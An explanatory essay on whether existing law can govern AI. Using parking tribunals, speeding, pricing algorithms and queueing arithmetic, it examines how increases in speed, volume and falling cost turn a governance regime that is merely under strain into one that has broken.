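# When Speed and Scale Break the Rules: Testing the Claim That Existing Law Is Enough for AI

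## How rules depend on human pace and volume

Most rules for everyday dealings developed around acts that a person had to perform one at a time, such as parking a car, writing a letter or placing an order to sell shares. Each act took time and usually some money, so officials could roughly predict how many there would be, and they worked at much the same pace as the people performing them. Computers began to weaken these limits on speed and volume decades ago, and artificial intelligence (AI) is weakening them further. People in AI policy often argue that existing law can cope because AI only does familiar things faster, more often and more cheaply. Judging that argument requires knowing how much a system of rules depends on the pace and number of the acts it governs.

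A governance regime is a set of rules together with the people and procedures that put them into practice. Those people set a rule, detect breaches of it, decide disputed cases, impose remedies, and revise the rule when it works badly. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) divides enforcement into five slightly different tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing tools to respond to it, applying those tools, assessing the results, and modifying the approach. On both lists, most of the work comes after the rule is made.

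### The five jobs in parking

Parking enforcement in Britain is a good place to watch these jobs, because the rules are simple and the numbers are public.

When a council limits parking on a street to one hour, it also sets a penalty for overstaying, which in London can reach £160. The right amount depends on how often the council expects wardens to catch people. If they catch one overstay in twenty, a driver who regularly overstays and is charged the full £160 pays an average of £8 each time. If a camera catches every overstay, the average rises to £160, even though the rule hasn't changed. If wardens issue the same number of tickets but overstays increase tenfold, the average falls from £8 to 80p.

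Officers on foot still detect most parking violations on public streets. According to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), a civil enforcement officer usually issues the parking ticket, and councils may rely on cameras only in certain regulated circumstances, for example outside schools. (The tribunal hears drivers' appeals in Wales and in England outside London.) An officer on foot covers a few streets a day. The officer can also see that a driver is helping someone into a wheelchair and decide not to issue a ticket. The parking limit doesn't mention this judgement, but it matters because the adjudicators who hear appeals later have no discretion and cannot take mitigating circumstances into account.

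Deciding cases has the tightest limits on volume. London's councils and its transport authority issued 9,462,185 penalty notices for parking, bus lane and moving traffic offences in 2024–25, according to The Independent's *Drivers in London hit by almost 10 million fines over past year*. Drivers lodged 47,935 appeals, about one for every 200 notices. London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 49 adjudicators besides the chief, and together they decided 43,193 appeals of all types, a little under 900 each. If drivers appealed one notice in twenty, the same adjudicators would face about 473,000 cases a year, roughly eleven times as many as they decided.

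No law prevents that, and an appeal is free. Adjudicators allowed 19,625 appeals, more than half of them because the council chose not to contest the case, so the low rate of appeal doesn't show that nearly all the tickets are sound. People with good grounds are presumably more likely to appeal, so the other tickets are probably sounder than these, but nobody has tested them. The tribunal can handle its caseload because most people pay the reduced penalty rather than spend an evening appealing.

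Remedies depend on tracing a person who can be held responsible. A number plate leads to a registered keeper, who has an address and some money. When criminals copy a plate, it leads to the wrong person. The London adjudicators describe motorists who receive tickets, sometimes many, because their plates have been copied. Often their only evidence is the reference number of a report to the police or the national fraud line, and neither the council nor the adjudicator can open the report.

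Revising the law takes the longest. Tickets in private car parks are contractual claims by the operator, not official penalties, and complaints about them led Parliament to pass an Act in 2019 that was meant to rein in rogue operators. Operators issued 6.8 million tickets in the year before the Act and 14.4 million in the year to March 2025, according to the RAC's *Private parking companies issue a record 14.4m tickets to drivers*, which counts requests for vehicle owners' details. In 2026, STV News' *Drivers handed 48,000 parking tickets every day by private firms* still reported a call for the regulatory framework to be put in place. A seven-year wait may be tolerable when a practice barely changes, but in this case the number of tickets issued each year more than doubled.

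### Volume, speed and cost

When people say that a technology "scales up" an activity, they may mean that there are more acts, that each act finishes sooner, or that each act costs less. Writers often treat these changes as one because they tend to occur together, but each strains different functions of the rules and calls for a different response.

Volume most directly affects detecting breaches and deciding cases. The London tribunal registered 42,193 appeals in one year and 48,484 in the next. Its adjudicators decided nearly a quarter more cases than the year before, but the backlog still grew. The tribunal responded by appointing 18 new adjudicators and moving more hearings online. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal, with 21 part-time adjudicators and a chief, received 27,825 appeals and court referrals in 2025–26 and reports no backlog. So a rise in volume can be an ordinary problem that money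 and recruitment solve. It is harder to say when they stop solving it, and the answer depends on what counts as a regime breaking rather than merely struggling.

Speed differs from volume because hiring more people may not help. Response time is how long the people who run a regime take to notice an event and act on it. In London, a parking appeal waits at least 28 days for a hearing. The regulations require 21 days so that both sides can prepare their evidence, and the adjudicators add a week in case the post is late. Doubling the number of adjudicators would not shorten that wait. The delay hardly matters for parking, because the car has already moved and the penalty works just as well a month later. It would matter a great deal if the harm were complete within seconds and irreversible. A penalty might then deter the next offender or compensate the victim, but it could not limit the damage.

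Speed can cause problems for regulators even when nobody breaks a rule. In *Speed*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2021) argues that fast computing threatens existing models of regulation in securities and competition law merely by letting people do lawful things, such as trading shares or comparing and adjusting prices, more quickly than anyone had thought possible. He concedes that many of these problems are practical rather than conceptual, and that they apply to technologies other than AI.

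The literature on regulation and technology often uses the term friction for the time, money, skill or effort that an act requires. Friction limits how often people do something, even when no rule does. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, describes "latent structural constraints", physical or technological barriers that regulate conduct without any help from the law, and argues that privacy has depended on them as well as on legal rights. Chesterman gives the example of divorce records. They were public in principle, but while the only copy was on paper in a government office, an employer or acquaintance was very unlikely to find it. That protection disappeared once the records were online and searchable, even though the same people had the right to see them as before.

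Private parking tickets show what happens when enforcement becomes easier and cheaper. An operator pays the government's vehicle licensing agency £2.50 for an owner's details, as STV News reports, and can then demand £100. Much of the monitoring is done with cameras that read number plates. Operators can therefore profit from pursuing overstays that no one would have sent a warden to look for. Small error rates also matter more at this volume. A warden who misread three plates in a hundred would cause a handful of disputes a week. The consumer organisation Which? cites an estimate that number-plate cameras, on roads as well as in car parks, are right about 97% of the time, and calculates that this still leaves more than two million wrong readings a day.

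The trouble is worst when one stage of a regime starts to take less work but the next takes as much as before. Thirty more councils outside London took up powers to enforce moving traffic rules in 2025–26, using approved cameras, and appeals over such offences rose from 852 to 1,963. Cameras make offences easier to detect, but each appeal still takes as much work to decide. AI can create the same imbalance by making appeals easier for drivers to prepare. The London Tribunals adjudicators accept AI as a legitimate tool for legal research and say that its use is growing, but in one appeal five of the seven cases that a driver cited did not exist, and the other two were irrelevant. The driver had saved research time, but the tribunal had to look up all seven cases.

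Effort also carries information. An official who receives a long, carefully argued letter can assume that its author cared enough to write it. Once a program can produce that letter in seconds, the official learns much less from it, even if only one arrives.

### Coverage and effectiveness

A rule has coverage when it applies to an act on paper. A regime is effective when it prevents, corrects or punishes the acts its rules cover. Coverage can far exceed effectiveness, as with speeding.

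Nobody disputes that driving at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone is illegal, but many drivers break the speed limit. The British government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that in free-flowing traffic in 2024, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% exceeded it on motorways. Auto Express' *Speeding at an all time high!* reports that police in England and Wales caught just over 2.5 million speeding offences that year, the most since comparable records began in 2011. These figures don't give a detection rate, but they allow a rough upper bound. Police caught about 7,000 offences a day. If that were one in a hundred, drivers would commit about 700,000 offences a day, or roughly one for every forty of the 30 million or so cars in the two countries. Since more than two in five cars exceed the limit on open roads, police must catch far fewer than one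 offence in a hundred.

Speed limits still have some effect. The share of cars over the limit fell between 2018 and 2024 on both 30 mph roads and motorways, and police figures don't include drivers who slow down for fear of a camera. A very low detection rate can be enough if the penalty is large enough to deter people and the number of offences has a natural ceiling. Speeding has one because each driver can speed in only one car at a time. Without that ceiling, the same detection rate might be far too low.

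Sometimes officials cannot even tell how effective they are. Baldwin and Black describe how fishing quotas were policed in British waters, where inspectors had the budget to check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied on skippers to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. Government auditors called the number of undetected infringements "impossible to determine", even though the quota covered every fish a boat landed. Likewise, saying that a new use of AI "is already illegal" means that existing law covers it, but leaves open whether that law is effective.

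### Why this matters for AI in late 2026

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, filling in forms and sending messages, without a person approving each one. Agents can now finish long tasks unattended, and one user can run many at once. Parking enforcement assumes that tedious paperwork and lost time will deter some people from appealing, but these don't deter an agent. The person who started the agent may also never read what it sent.

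It is unclear how much of this is already happening. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the head of Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, attributed 57.5% of requests for web content to automated systems and 42.5% to people. That count includes every kind of bot, even those unrelated to AI agents. Rijo's *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026) gives narrower figures from the security company HUMAN. In October 2026, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages, so the agents HUMAN can see are mostly shopping or browsing, not lodging appeals. Meta and OpenAI accounted for 89% of those requests, which might make the traffic easier to govern than if it came from thousands of separate senders. But these figures are shares, not totals, and they are little help in judging how hard it would be to use the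 same agents to file with a tribunal that charges no fee.

Regulators, courts and companies have already dealt with sudden changes in speed, volume or cost. Existing rules worked better for card fraud, document discovery and algorithmic pricing than for surveillance and copying, spam, automated share trading, automated propaganda, AI-written claims and human review that has become a formality.

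## The argument that existing law is enough

People who say that existing law can cope with AI seldom set out their reasoning in full. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Law governs what people do, whatever tool they use.
2. AI does familiar things faster, more often or more cheaply.
3. A change in amount alters neither which rule applies nor whether the rule works.

Therefore existing rules suffice.

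Defenders usually argue for the first premise, give examples of the second and leave the third unstated, although the conclusion depends mostly on the third.

### The law of the horse

The best-known version of the argument is thirty years old and concerns the internet. Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, took the title of *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* from a law school dean who was proud of not offering a course on horses. Many cases involve people selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them, but a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand the law of injuries. Easterbrook thought the same was true of computer networks, and that lawyers should develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to networks.

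Easterbrook also came close to stating premise 3. Computer networks had made copying cheaper, as the printing press had done centuries earlier. He argued that this might tempt more people to break the law, and so justify more prosecutors, but that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". This claim is narrower than premise 3, because he accepted that cheaper copying could make the law work less well and proposed more enforcement of the same rule.

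Easterbrook's discussion of photocopiers suggests that the remedy doesn't always come about. A clearing house asked people who copied journal articles to send it 50 cents a page. Easterbrook assumed that his listeners never paid, because the limits of the fair use exception were unclear and mailing two quarters was a nuisance. Publishers instead charged libraries more, over $2,000 a year for some scientific and medical journals, in effect charging for copying in advance. This was a clumsy solution. One finance journal charged a law school the same $750 as an investment bank, and the law school cancelled its subscription.

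Easterbrook was cautious mainly because so little was known about cyberspace. He expected what he knew to be out of date within five years, and he thought legislators were most likely to make mistakes when technology was changing fast. He wanted them to clarify property rights and let people bargain. Even that required some new arrangements, such as property rights in domain names and a standard way to attach copying terms to a computer file.

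Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that law is only one of four things that regulate behaviour. The others are social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or, on a network, the software. A shopkeeper who sells pornography can see that a customer is a child but a website could not, so the same ban on selling to minors would work far better in a shop than online. A shopper would also notice an employee following her around and timing how long she looked at each shelf, and could leave, whereas a visitor to a website notices nothing. Lessig proposed using law to change the software. Legislators could require browsers to offer a setting that tells websites the user is a child, and require the websites to act on it. Two companies then made about 90% of browsers, so compliance would have been easy to check.

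Lessig's examples are good evidence that a rule can apply without working, but weaker evidence that scale is what makes it fail. A website operator who can't see customers would have the same problem with one visitor a day. Tracking is closer to a problem of scale, since no shop could afford to have an employee follow every customer. Lessig's point here is much the same as Surden's about the barriers that used to protect privacy.

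### A guy named Bob

A hypothetical desert town in 1970 has three gas stations, with no others within 150 miles. At six every Monday morning, one owner climbs a ladder and raises the price on his sign by five cents a gallon, then lowers it again four hours later. If the other two owners start copying him and all three eventually keep the higher price, they have broken no law, provided they never agreed to do so.

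Ohlhausen (2017), then acting chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how competition law treats pricing algorithms in *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*. She compared a firm that uses an algorithm to watch the market to a business owner who buys binoculars so he can read his rivals' signs from his office and respond sooner. The law, she argued, bans neither. The case is different if competitors give their confidential pricing plans to one outside company, whose algorithm then sets prices for them all. Ohlhausen suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect rivals' secrets and tell everyone what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

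This is a good test for premise 1 because it directs attention to the conduct rather than the technology. But Bob works at human speed, so putting him in the algorithm's place also removes any difference that speed or volume might make.

Ohlhausen explained that the authorities leave parallel pricing alone because there is no sensible remedy. A court can hardly order a firm to ignore what its rivals publicly charge. Fortunately, she added, such pricing often breaks down, for example when products differ, sales are infrequent or one firm can secretly undercut the others. So the rule is tolerable partly because the conduct it permits often fails. Ohlhausen considered transparent prices the most important condition for keeping rivals' prices aligned, and she accepted that the binoculars make prices more transparent. If algorithms kept prices high in markets where informal coordination used to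 collapse, customers would pay more even though nobody had broken a rule. Only evidence from actual markets can show whether algorithms have this effect.

Ohlhausen, too, conceded that agencies might have to investigate differently, as they did when companies moved from paper to email, and consider the binoculars when reviewing mergers. But she wasn't worried that algorithms would make secret agreements impossible to detect. The Justice Department offers leniency to cartel members who confess early, and it had imposed about $11 billion in criminal price-fixing fines since 1997. This is a serious answer because the programme can expose agreements that outsiders haven't noticed, though it relies on someone who knows about the agreement and fears punishment.

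### The argument in 2026

In March, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommended that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely on existing regulators and industry standards. It also recommended that states not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, which comes close to making premise 3 a policy. Appealing a parking ticket is lawful without AI, so a state that wanted to cap the appeals an AI agent could file would presumably have to argue that the burden wasn't undue.

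The White House still wanted some new rules. It asked Congress to require age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It suggested that Congress consider protections against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices or likenesses. It also wanted more law enforcement against AI impersonation scams, much as Easterbrook had suggested more prosecutors in response to cheaper copying. Attorney General Todd Blanche took a harder line in September, saying of new AI laws, "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

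Chisholm (2026) defends the argument more fully in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. He argues that fraud law applies with or without AI, that civil-rights statutes govern algorithmic hiring, and that identity-theft law covers cloned voices. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada negligent after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Officials in the United States are acting on a similar view. *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are using consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to police AI.

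Some of the industry's harshest critics also rely on existing law. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and a federal override of state law. She sees these requests as attempts to escape the rules that bind everyone else. In her view, the threat of lawsuits deters companies from building dangerous products, because investors won't fund a product that carries high liability. But she also wants lawmakers to radically strengthen the existing regimes and add more safety laws. She and Chisholm agree on premise 1 and disagree about nearly everything that follows from it. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Marcus objects that some people on the right treat support for liability as an argument against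 regulation.

Nobody knows how well liability would deter the worst harms. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 experts because the effectiveness of legal measures against such harms is uncertain. A lawsuit also can't recover more than a company and its insurers can pay, so the threat of one deters catastrophes less than it deters defective cars.

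### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is mostly right, but some rules depend on the tool or assume that a human is using it. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez reviewed the academic literature for places where US regulation had fallen behind AI, or soon would, and found 50 gaps. In Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, he sorts them into four groups.

| Kind of gap | Share | What goes wrong | Example |
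|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 42% | Nobody is sure how a rule applies | Which weapons count as autonomous |
| Targeting | 26% | A rule catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones | Colorado's drunk-driving law may catch someone riding home in a fully self-driving car |
| Obsolescence | 20% | A rule becomes irrelevant or unenforceable | California's insurance discount for safe drivers, once software does the driving |
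| Novelty | 12% | New behaviour needs a tailored response | Safety certification for diagnostic software that keeps learning |

Gutierrez concluded that governments could close even the novel gaps by adapting existing policies, and that US policy was fairly well placed to handle AI. But adapting a policy often means rewriting it, so his conclusion doesn't mean that no rules need to change. The literature he reviewed also ends in February 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the gaps, those he classes as uncertainty or targeting, concern whether a rule applies or should apply. None of his four examples is a rule that stopped working because people began doing something more often. The review therefore provides very little evidence about premise 3, though it provides a good deal about coverage.

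Premise 2 is false in some cases, such as the diagnostic software, but a defender can admit this without giving up much by limiting the argument to familiar conduct. It is less clear what counts as familiar. Filing one parking appeal does, but filing one against every ticket in London would be new to the tribunal, even though each appeal might look like any other. If this is just familiar conduct in greater quantity, premise 2 is true, but the argument then depends on whether quantity matters.

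One of the two claims in Premise 3 is that the same rule still applies. This is usually correct, although many laws set limits by amount. Driving slightly faster is a change of degree, for example, but on many streets it becomes an offence above 30 mph.

The claim that the rule works as well as before is not always true. If parking overstays multiply and wardens issue no more tickets, the penalty deters less, even though nobody has changed the rule or found a loophole in it. Premise 1 does not support the claim, because it establishes only that the rule covers the conduct.

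A defender of existing law can still make Easterbrook's narrower and much better argument that more enforcement will restore a rule that has started to work less well. This will be right about London's parking tribunal if the new adjudicators clear the backlog. It would be wrong where no affordable number of officials could keep up, or where the damage was complete before any of them could act.

### Reasons to legislate slowly

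Even if premise 3 is false, a new law might not do better. Chisholm gives several reasons to doubt that it would, starting with the history of panics about technology. He cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, which describes a cycle of unconcern, rising panic, hysteria and fading fear. Printing, photography, cars and aeroplanes all caused alarm, so alarm about AI is poor evidence that the law has a gap. But in this account, fears fade partly because people address the risks. For cars, that included new safety rules, which Teachout traces to lawsuits over dangerous products.

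New rules can also have unintended effects. Chisholm cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers wearing seat belts drove more aggressively, which offset much of the safety gain. Regulators also have reasons to be too strict, because delaying a drug usually doesn't cause the scandal that approving a deadly one does.

Large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put small ones out of business. American rules require drone operators to keep their drones in sight unless they get a waiver. The government proposed easing that limit in 2025, but the change had not taken effect by October 2026. Chisholm points out that Amazon and Alphabet can bear the cost of seeking approval more easily than a startup can. This is an odd example to use in defending existing law, because the rule causing the trouble is an existing one. It is still a good reason not to legislate in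 a hurry, because a bad rule can take years to undo.

His most persuasive argument is that thousands of judges deciding real disputes can adjust the law gradually, whereas a statute drafted during a panic may turn a wrong guess into a lasting rule. Courts are well suited to many of the uncertain cases that make up Gutierrez's largest group, since judges routinely work out how an old rule applies to a new thing. They are less well suited to problems of volume, because they learn little about harms that are too small for anyone to sue over or whose victims never find out what happened. The Air Canada passenger, by contrast, knew which company to blame and had lost enough to bring a claim.

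### A strong version and a modest one

The strong version of the argument is that no new rules are needed. The modest version is that governments should start with existing law and legislate when someone shows a gap. People often defend the modest version and then conclude that no new rules are needed.

A single good counterexample would defeat the strong version of the argument. It would be a case in which the law clearly covered the act and officials made a serious effort to enforce it with reasonable resources, but the harm continued until someone introduced a different kind of rule.

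Few people who consider the issues one by one hold the strong version of this argument. ITIF's *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024) examines 28 concerns about AI and recommends new or updated regulation for ten, including AI-specific rules for four. Fraud and identity theft are among the four. ITIF also includes government surveillance, because AI makes large volumes of data easier to analyse. ITIF, a think tank that wants to avoid unnecessary regulation, thinks this change of degree needs its own rule.

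The modest version is harder to refute, because anyone who holds it already expects to find gaps. Chisholm asks lawmakers who want a rule before anyone is hurt to name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it. That is hard to fault as a description of careful lawmaking. Evidence that waiting for proof does too much harm would count against it, for example if an injury was severe and irreversible before anyone could demonstrate the gap. Proof may also be unobtainable, as with British fishing quotas, where nobody could tell how many breaches went undetected. Even clear proof may not bring a timely remedy, as drivers who complained about private parking tickets found.

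## What makes a change of degree a break

Easterbrook's remedy was more enforcement when a rule had started to work less well, and London's parking tribunal tried something similar when it appointed 18 new adjudicators. This remedy works for some overloaded regimes and fails for others. Legal writers often blur the difference by saying that a rule "doesn't scale", which can mean that there is more harm, a new kind of harm, or just more work than officials can keep up with.

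### "Scale is more" and "scale is different"

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) try to make the term "scale" more precise. "Scale is more" when an activity has the same kinds of effects as before, in larger amounts. In the simplest case, harm grows in proportion to the number of acts, so a thousand privacy violations do a thousand times the harm of one, but they also allow for harm that grows faster or slower. "Scale is different" when enough of the activity produces new kinds of effects.

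Even when greater scale only brings more accidents of the same kind, the legal result can change abruptly. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a $50,000 safety device would prevent a $100,000 accident that has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each time a machine is used, an expected loss of $10 per use. Over 1,000 uses the expected loss is $10,000, less than the price of the device, so leaving it out is not negligent. Over 10,000 uses the expected loss rises to $100,000, and leaving it out is negligent. Defenders of existing law can fairly claim this as a success, since the result changed without any amendment to the law.

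McKenna and Hartzog's clearest example of "scale is different" is herd immunity. Once enough people are immune, a disease stops spreading through the population, which protects even people whose own vaccine failed. They overstate the point by treating this as all or nothing, so that a population with 80% of the necessary immunity doesn't have 80% of the effect. Suppose each infected person would infect four others if nobody were immune. With 60% immune, the average falls to 1.6 and an outbreak still grows. With 80% immune, it falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Every extra immune person slows the spread, on either side of the 75% threshold, but outbreaks shrink only above it. Their stronger argument is that a virus that keeps circulating has more chances to mutate into strains that existing vaccines don't cover.

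Ohm (2018), in *Regulating at Scale*, thinks that the law handles size badly even when the kinds of harm are not new. Most laws, he writes, treat all companies alike or treat one twice as large as only twice as harmful. Penalties often rise in the same proportional way, at $10,000 for each victim of wiretapping or around $40,000 for each child monitored by a company without parental consent. Ohm argues that a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as powerful and potentially harmful as one with ten million, because it can expand into any country with internet access without attending to local regulators, and because size itself brings power, particularly in AI. He also argues that people may feel more need to prevent a small harm to a million users out of a billion than the same harm to ten out of ten thousand, although the rate is identical. This last argument is a weak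 criticism of penalties per victim, which would already be 100,000 times higher in the larger case.

Multiplying damages by the number of victims can also produce sums that few companies could pay. At $10,000 each, a million victims would be owed $10 billion. Courts sometimes refuse to impose any liability when the numbers are large. McKenna and Hartzog cite an American rule that bars claims for financial loss unless it results from injury to a person or damage to property. The usual justification is that liability would otherwise become unmanageable.

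They describe four ways in which scale can be different, and accept that these overlap. One is that an activity starts to affect people who took no part in it. A single browsing history reveals little about anyone else, but a company with millions of histories can find patterns and apply them to people whose data it never collected.

New problems can also emerge. McKenna and Hartzog cite work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on arbitrary hiring decisions. Suppose ten employers each reject half their applicants for arbitrary reasons. If their reasons are unrelated, someone who applies to all ten has about one chance in a thousand of being rejected by all of them. If they all use the same software, the chance is one in two. The average number of rejections is the same in both cases, so the problem comes from employers sharing a tool. Automated hiring could grow without causing it if each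 employer used different software.

Sometimes scale undermines the assumptions behind a rule. Dark patterns are manipulative designs, such as extra steps a website adds when a user tries to cancel an account. Each one looks trivial, so a regulator who considers it alone may dismiss it. A program that copies public web pages collects more than any person would have had time to, though it may seem equivalent to a person taking notes. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, describes how the social use of technology can alter the setting people imagine when they discuss policy.

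Lastly, a change in scale may change which solutions are workable. A right to see and delete one's data is useful against one company but exhausting to exercise against thousands. Officials can realistically pursue the people behind a billion false posts if there are a hundred of them, but not if there are a million.

Growth can also reduce the need for a rule. Electric cars at first endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. McKenna and Hartzog point out that if all cars were electric, people probably wouldn't rely on engine noise. The rule would then matter most while quiet cars were common enough to be dangerous but too rare for people to have adapted to them. Blind pedestrians, however, would always need the noise.

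The physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known general argument of this kind in *More Is Different* (1972). As *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) summarises it, chemistry is subject to the laws of physics, but scientists can't infer chemistry from those laws. But Anderson thought there might be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex cultural ones.

### Strain and break

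McKenna and Hartzog classify the effects of an activity, and they warn that a new legal response doesn't prove that the effects are new. Deciding whether existing law is enough also requires distinguishing a governance regime under strain from one that has broken. A regime is under strain when it has too much to do, but more of the same staff and procedures could relieve it at a feasible cost. It has broken when it has lost a function that more of the same staff and procedures cannot restore at a feasible cost, and so needs a different kind of instrument. These are working definitions, not legal terms.

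Whether a harm is new in kind doesn't determine whether existing officials can deal with it. Ten thousand false claims may do only more of the same harm, yet overwhelm the office that has to check them. Officials may also be able to deal with a new kind of harm using the powers they already have. For example, if the shared hiring software also discriminated by race, one successful case against its maker might correct the decisions of all ten employers.

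Any of these signs suggests a break:

- Expanding the staff in proportion to the workload doesn't restore the function, or costs far more than the function is worth.
- The regime's outputs, such as approvals or consents, stop meaning what they meant.
- The harm is complete before anyone can respond.

They are rough tests, and people can misread all of them.

### When hiring in proportion fails

Imagine an office that can decide 100 cases a day. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, take varying amounts of time and pass through a single desk in order. As long as arrivals average less than capacity, the mean time from filing to decision, in days, is

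1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both measured in cases per day.

| Arrivals per day | Mean number of cases in the office | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 0.05 days |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 days |
| 99 | 99 | 1 day |
| 110 | Grows by about 10 a day | Keeps growing |

A 24% increase in arrivals, from 80 to 99, makes the delay 20 times as long. The office still has enough capacity on average, but cases arrive in bunches, and idle time on a quiet morning can't be used on a busy afternoon. At 80 arrivals the office has enough slack to clear each bunch quickly, and almost none of that slack is left at 99.

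Although delays have multiplied by 20, the system is only under strain, because raising capacity from 100 to 119 brings the delay back to 0.05 days. At 110 arrivals, the backlog would grow forever with a capacity of 100, but a capacity of 130 also brings the delay down to 0.05 days. Real tribunals have many adjudicators and less random caseloads, so their figures would differ. But a long delay or a growing backlog is poor evidence of a break until someone has worked out what it would cost to catch up.

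Sometimes hiring enough staff would plainly cost too much. If free automated filing brought 10,000 cases a day, the office would need about a hundred times its present staff. Hiring can also attract more cases. When filing is free, the wait may be the main deterrent, so if new staff shorten it, more people file and the wait returns. The security technologist Schneier (2024) similarly predicts in *How AI Will Change Democracy* that arbitration by AI would be much cheaper and would therefore probably lead to many more contract disputes.

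The work can also grow faster than the number of acts if officials have to deal with how the acts affect one another. Ten people form 45 pairs, but a hundred form 4,950. *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) models an organisation in which some pairs of workers clash and managers deal with the clashes. In one illustration, a fifth of all pairs clash, and each manager handles ten clashes and costs half of what a worker produces. With 200 workers, there would be nearly 4,000 clashes and nearly 400 managers, whose cost would use up almost everything the workers produced. To grow further, the organisation would have to split into units that kept most workers apart.

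Yang and colleagues also collected data on real organisations and cities. A US city with twice the working population has about 2.4 times as many lawyers. A federal agency with twice the employees has only about 1.9 times as many managers, and these agencies are already divided into departments. This is evidence about coordination, not law enforcement, and big cities may have extra lawyers because firms there serve clients elsewhere. But it is a good reason to ask whether the acts that a regime governs interact. Parking appeals mostly don't, so ten times the appeals should need roughly ten times the adjudicators.

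### When outputs lose their meaning

A legal regime can keep up with its workload and still fail. Much of privacy law relies on consent. A company shows a notice, the user clicks to agree, and the click counts as permission. If people saw one notice a month, a click would be reasonable evidence that they had considered it. But they see far too many for that, and McKenna and Hartzog argue that the system leaves people unable to choose meaningfully about even a single notice. Adding more notices makes this worse, because each one leaves people less attention for the others.

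Schneier expects lawsuits to lose their value as a signal if they become free, much as long letters to officials do once software can write them. Suppose an office receives 100 complaints, 90 of them from people with a serious grievance. If software then makes complaining effortless, the office might receive 1,000 complaints, with only the same 90 being serious. The share of serious complaints would fall from 90% to 9%. Extra staff would help if they could identify the serious complaints by reading them. If the software makes every complaint equally persuasive, the office will need other evidence, such as a conversation with the person complaining. It could also charge a fee, but that would deter poor people with good grounds, who may have the most to gain from an easier way to complain.

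Some outputs can lose their old meaning without doing any damage. Schneier says everyone knows that a machine signs politicians' holiday cards. The cards mislead nobody and no decision depends on them, so their loss of meaning is not a sign that anything has broken.

### When the harm is over first

More staff can decide more cases but may not be able to act any sooner, as with the 28-day minimum wait for a parking appeal in London. A regime that relies on stepping in before the damage becomes permanent will fail when

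harm per second × response time > the harm that someone can undo

Suppose a thief's program takes £2,000 a second from a bank's customers. Staff need ten minutes to notice and stop it, and the bank can recover up to £1 million. By then the program has taken £1.2 million, so £200,000 is lost for good. If better alarms cut the response time to five minutes, the program would take £600,000, and the bank could recover all of it. But at £200,000 a second, staff would have only five seconds to stop the program before the losses exceeded what the bank could recover, and hiring more staff wouldn't help.

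The bank would then need an advance control. It could cap the amount that can leave an account each minute, which lowers the harm per second, or let software block suspicious payments, which shortens the response time. It could also hold payments for a day before they become final, which would increase the amount it could undo. Stock exchanges use automatic trading halts for much the same reason.

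The formula assumes that harm accumulates steadily. When harm accelerates, the same delay allows more of it. Scientific American's *How a Landmark Physics Paper from the 1970s Uncannily Describes the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how, when cases double every three days, the nature of the problems and their solutions changes several times a week. At that rate, cases would grow 16-fold during the twelve days it might take to prepare a measure.

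Irreversible harm is a useful sign of a break where greater speed has removed a chance to intervene that officials used to have, and where the threat of punishment doesn't make up for the loss. Harm can also be irreversible without a break. A murder is usually over before the police arrive, but the law against murder has never depended mainly on their arriving in time. It relies on deterrence and on most people not wanting to kill anyone.

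### Two objections

A difference of degree can become a difference of kind even if no exact line separates them. A philosopher might object that one more automated complaint never turns strain into a break, so no number of complaints can. But the same reasoning would prove that there is no difference between day and night, since no particular second of dusk divides them. A blurred boundary makes some cases hard to classify, while others, like noon and midnight, remain clear.

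Part of the boundary in the queue example is sharp, because the backlog settles if arrivals stay below 100 a day and doesn't if they go above it. The rest is blurred because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "feasible cost". An office that needs a fifth more staff is under strain, and one that needs a hundred times as many has almost certainly broken, even if nobody can say exactly where the break occurs between those points.

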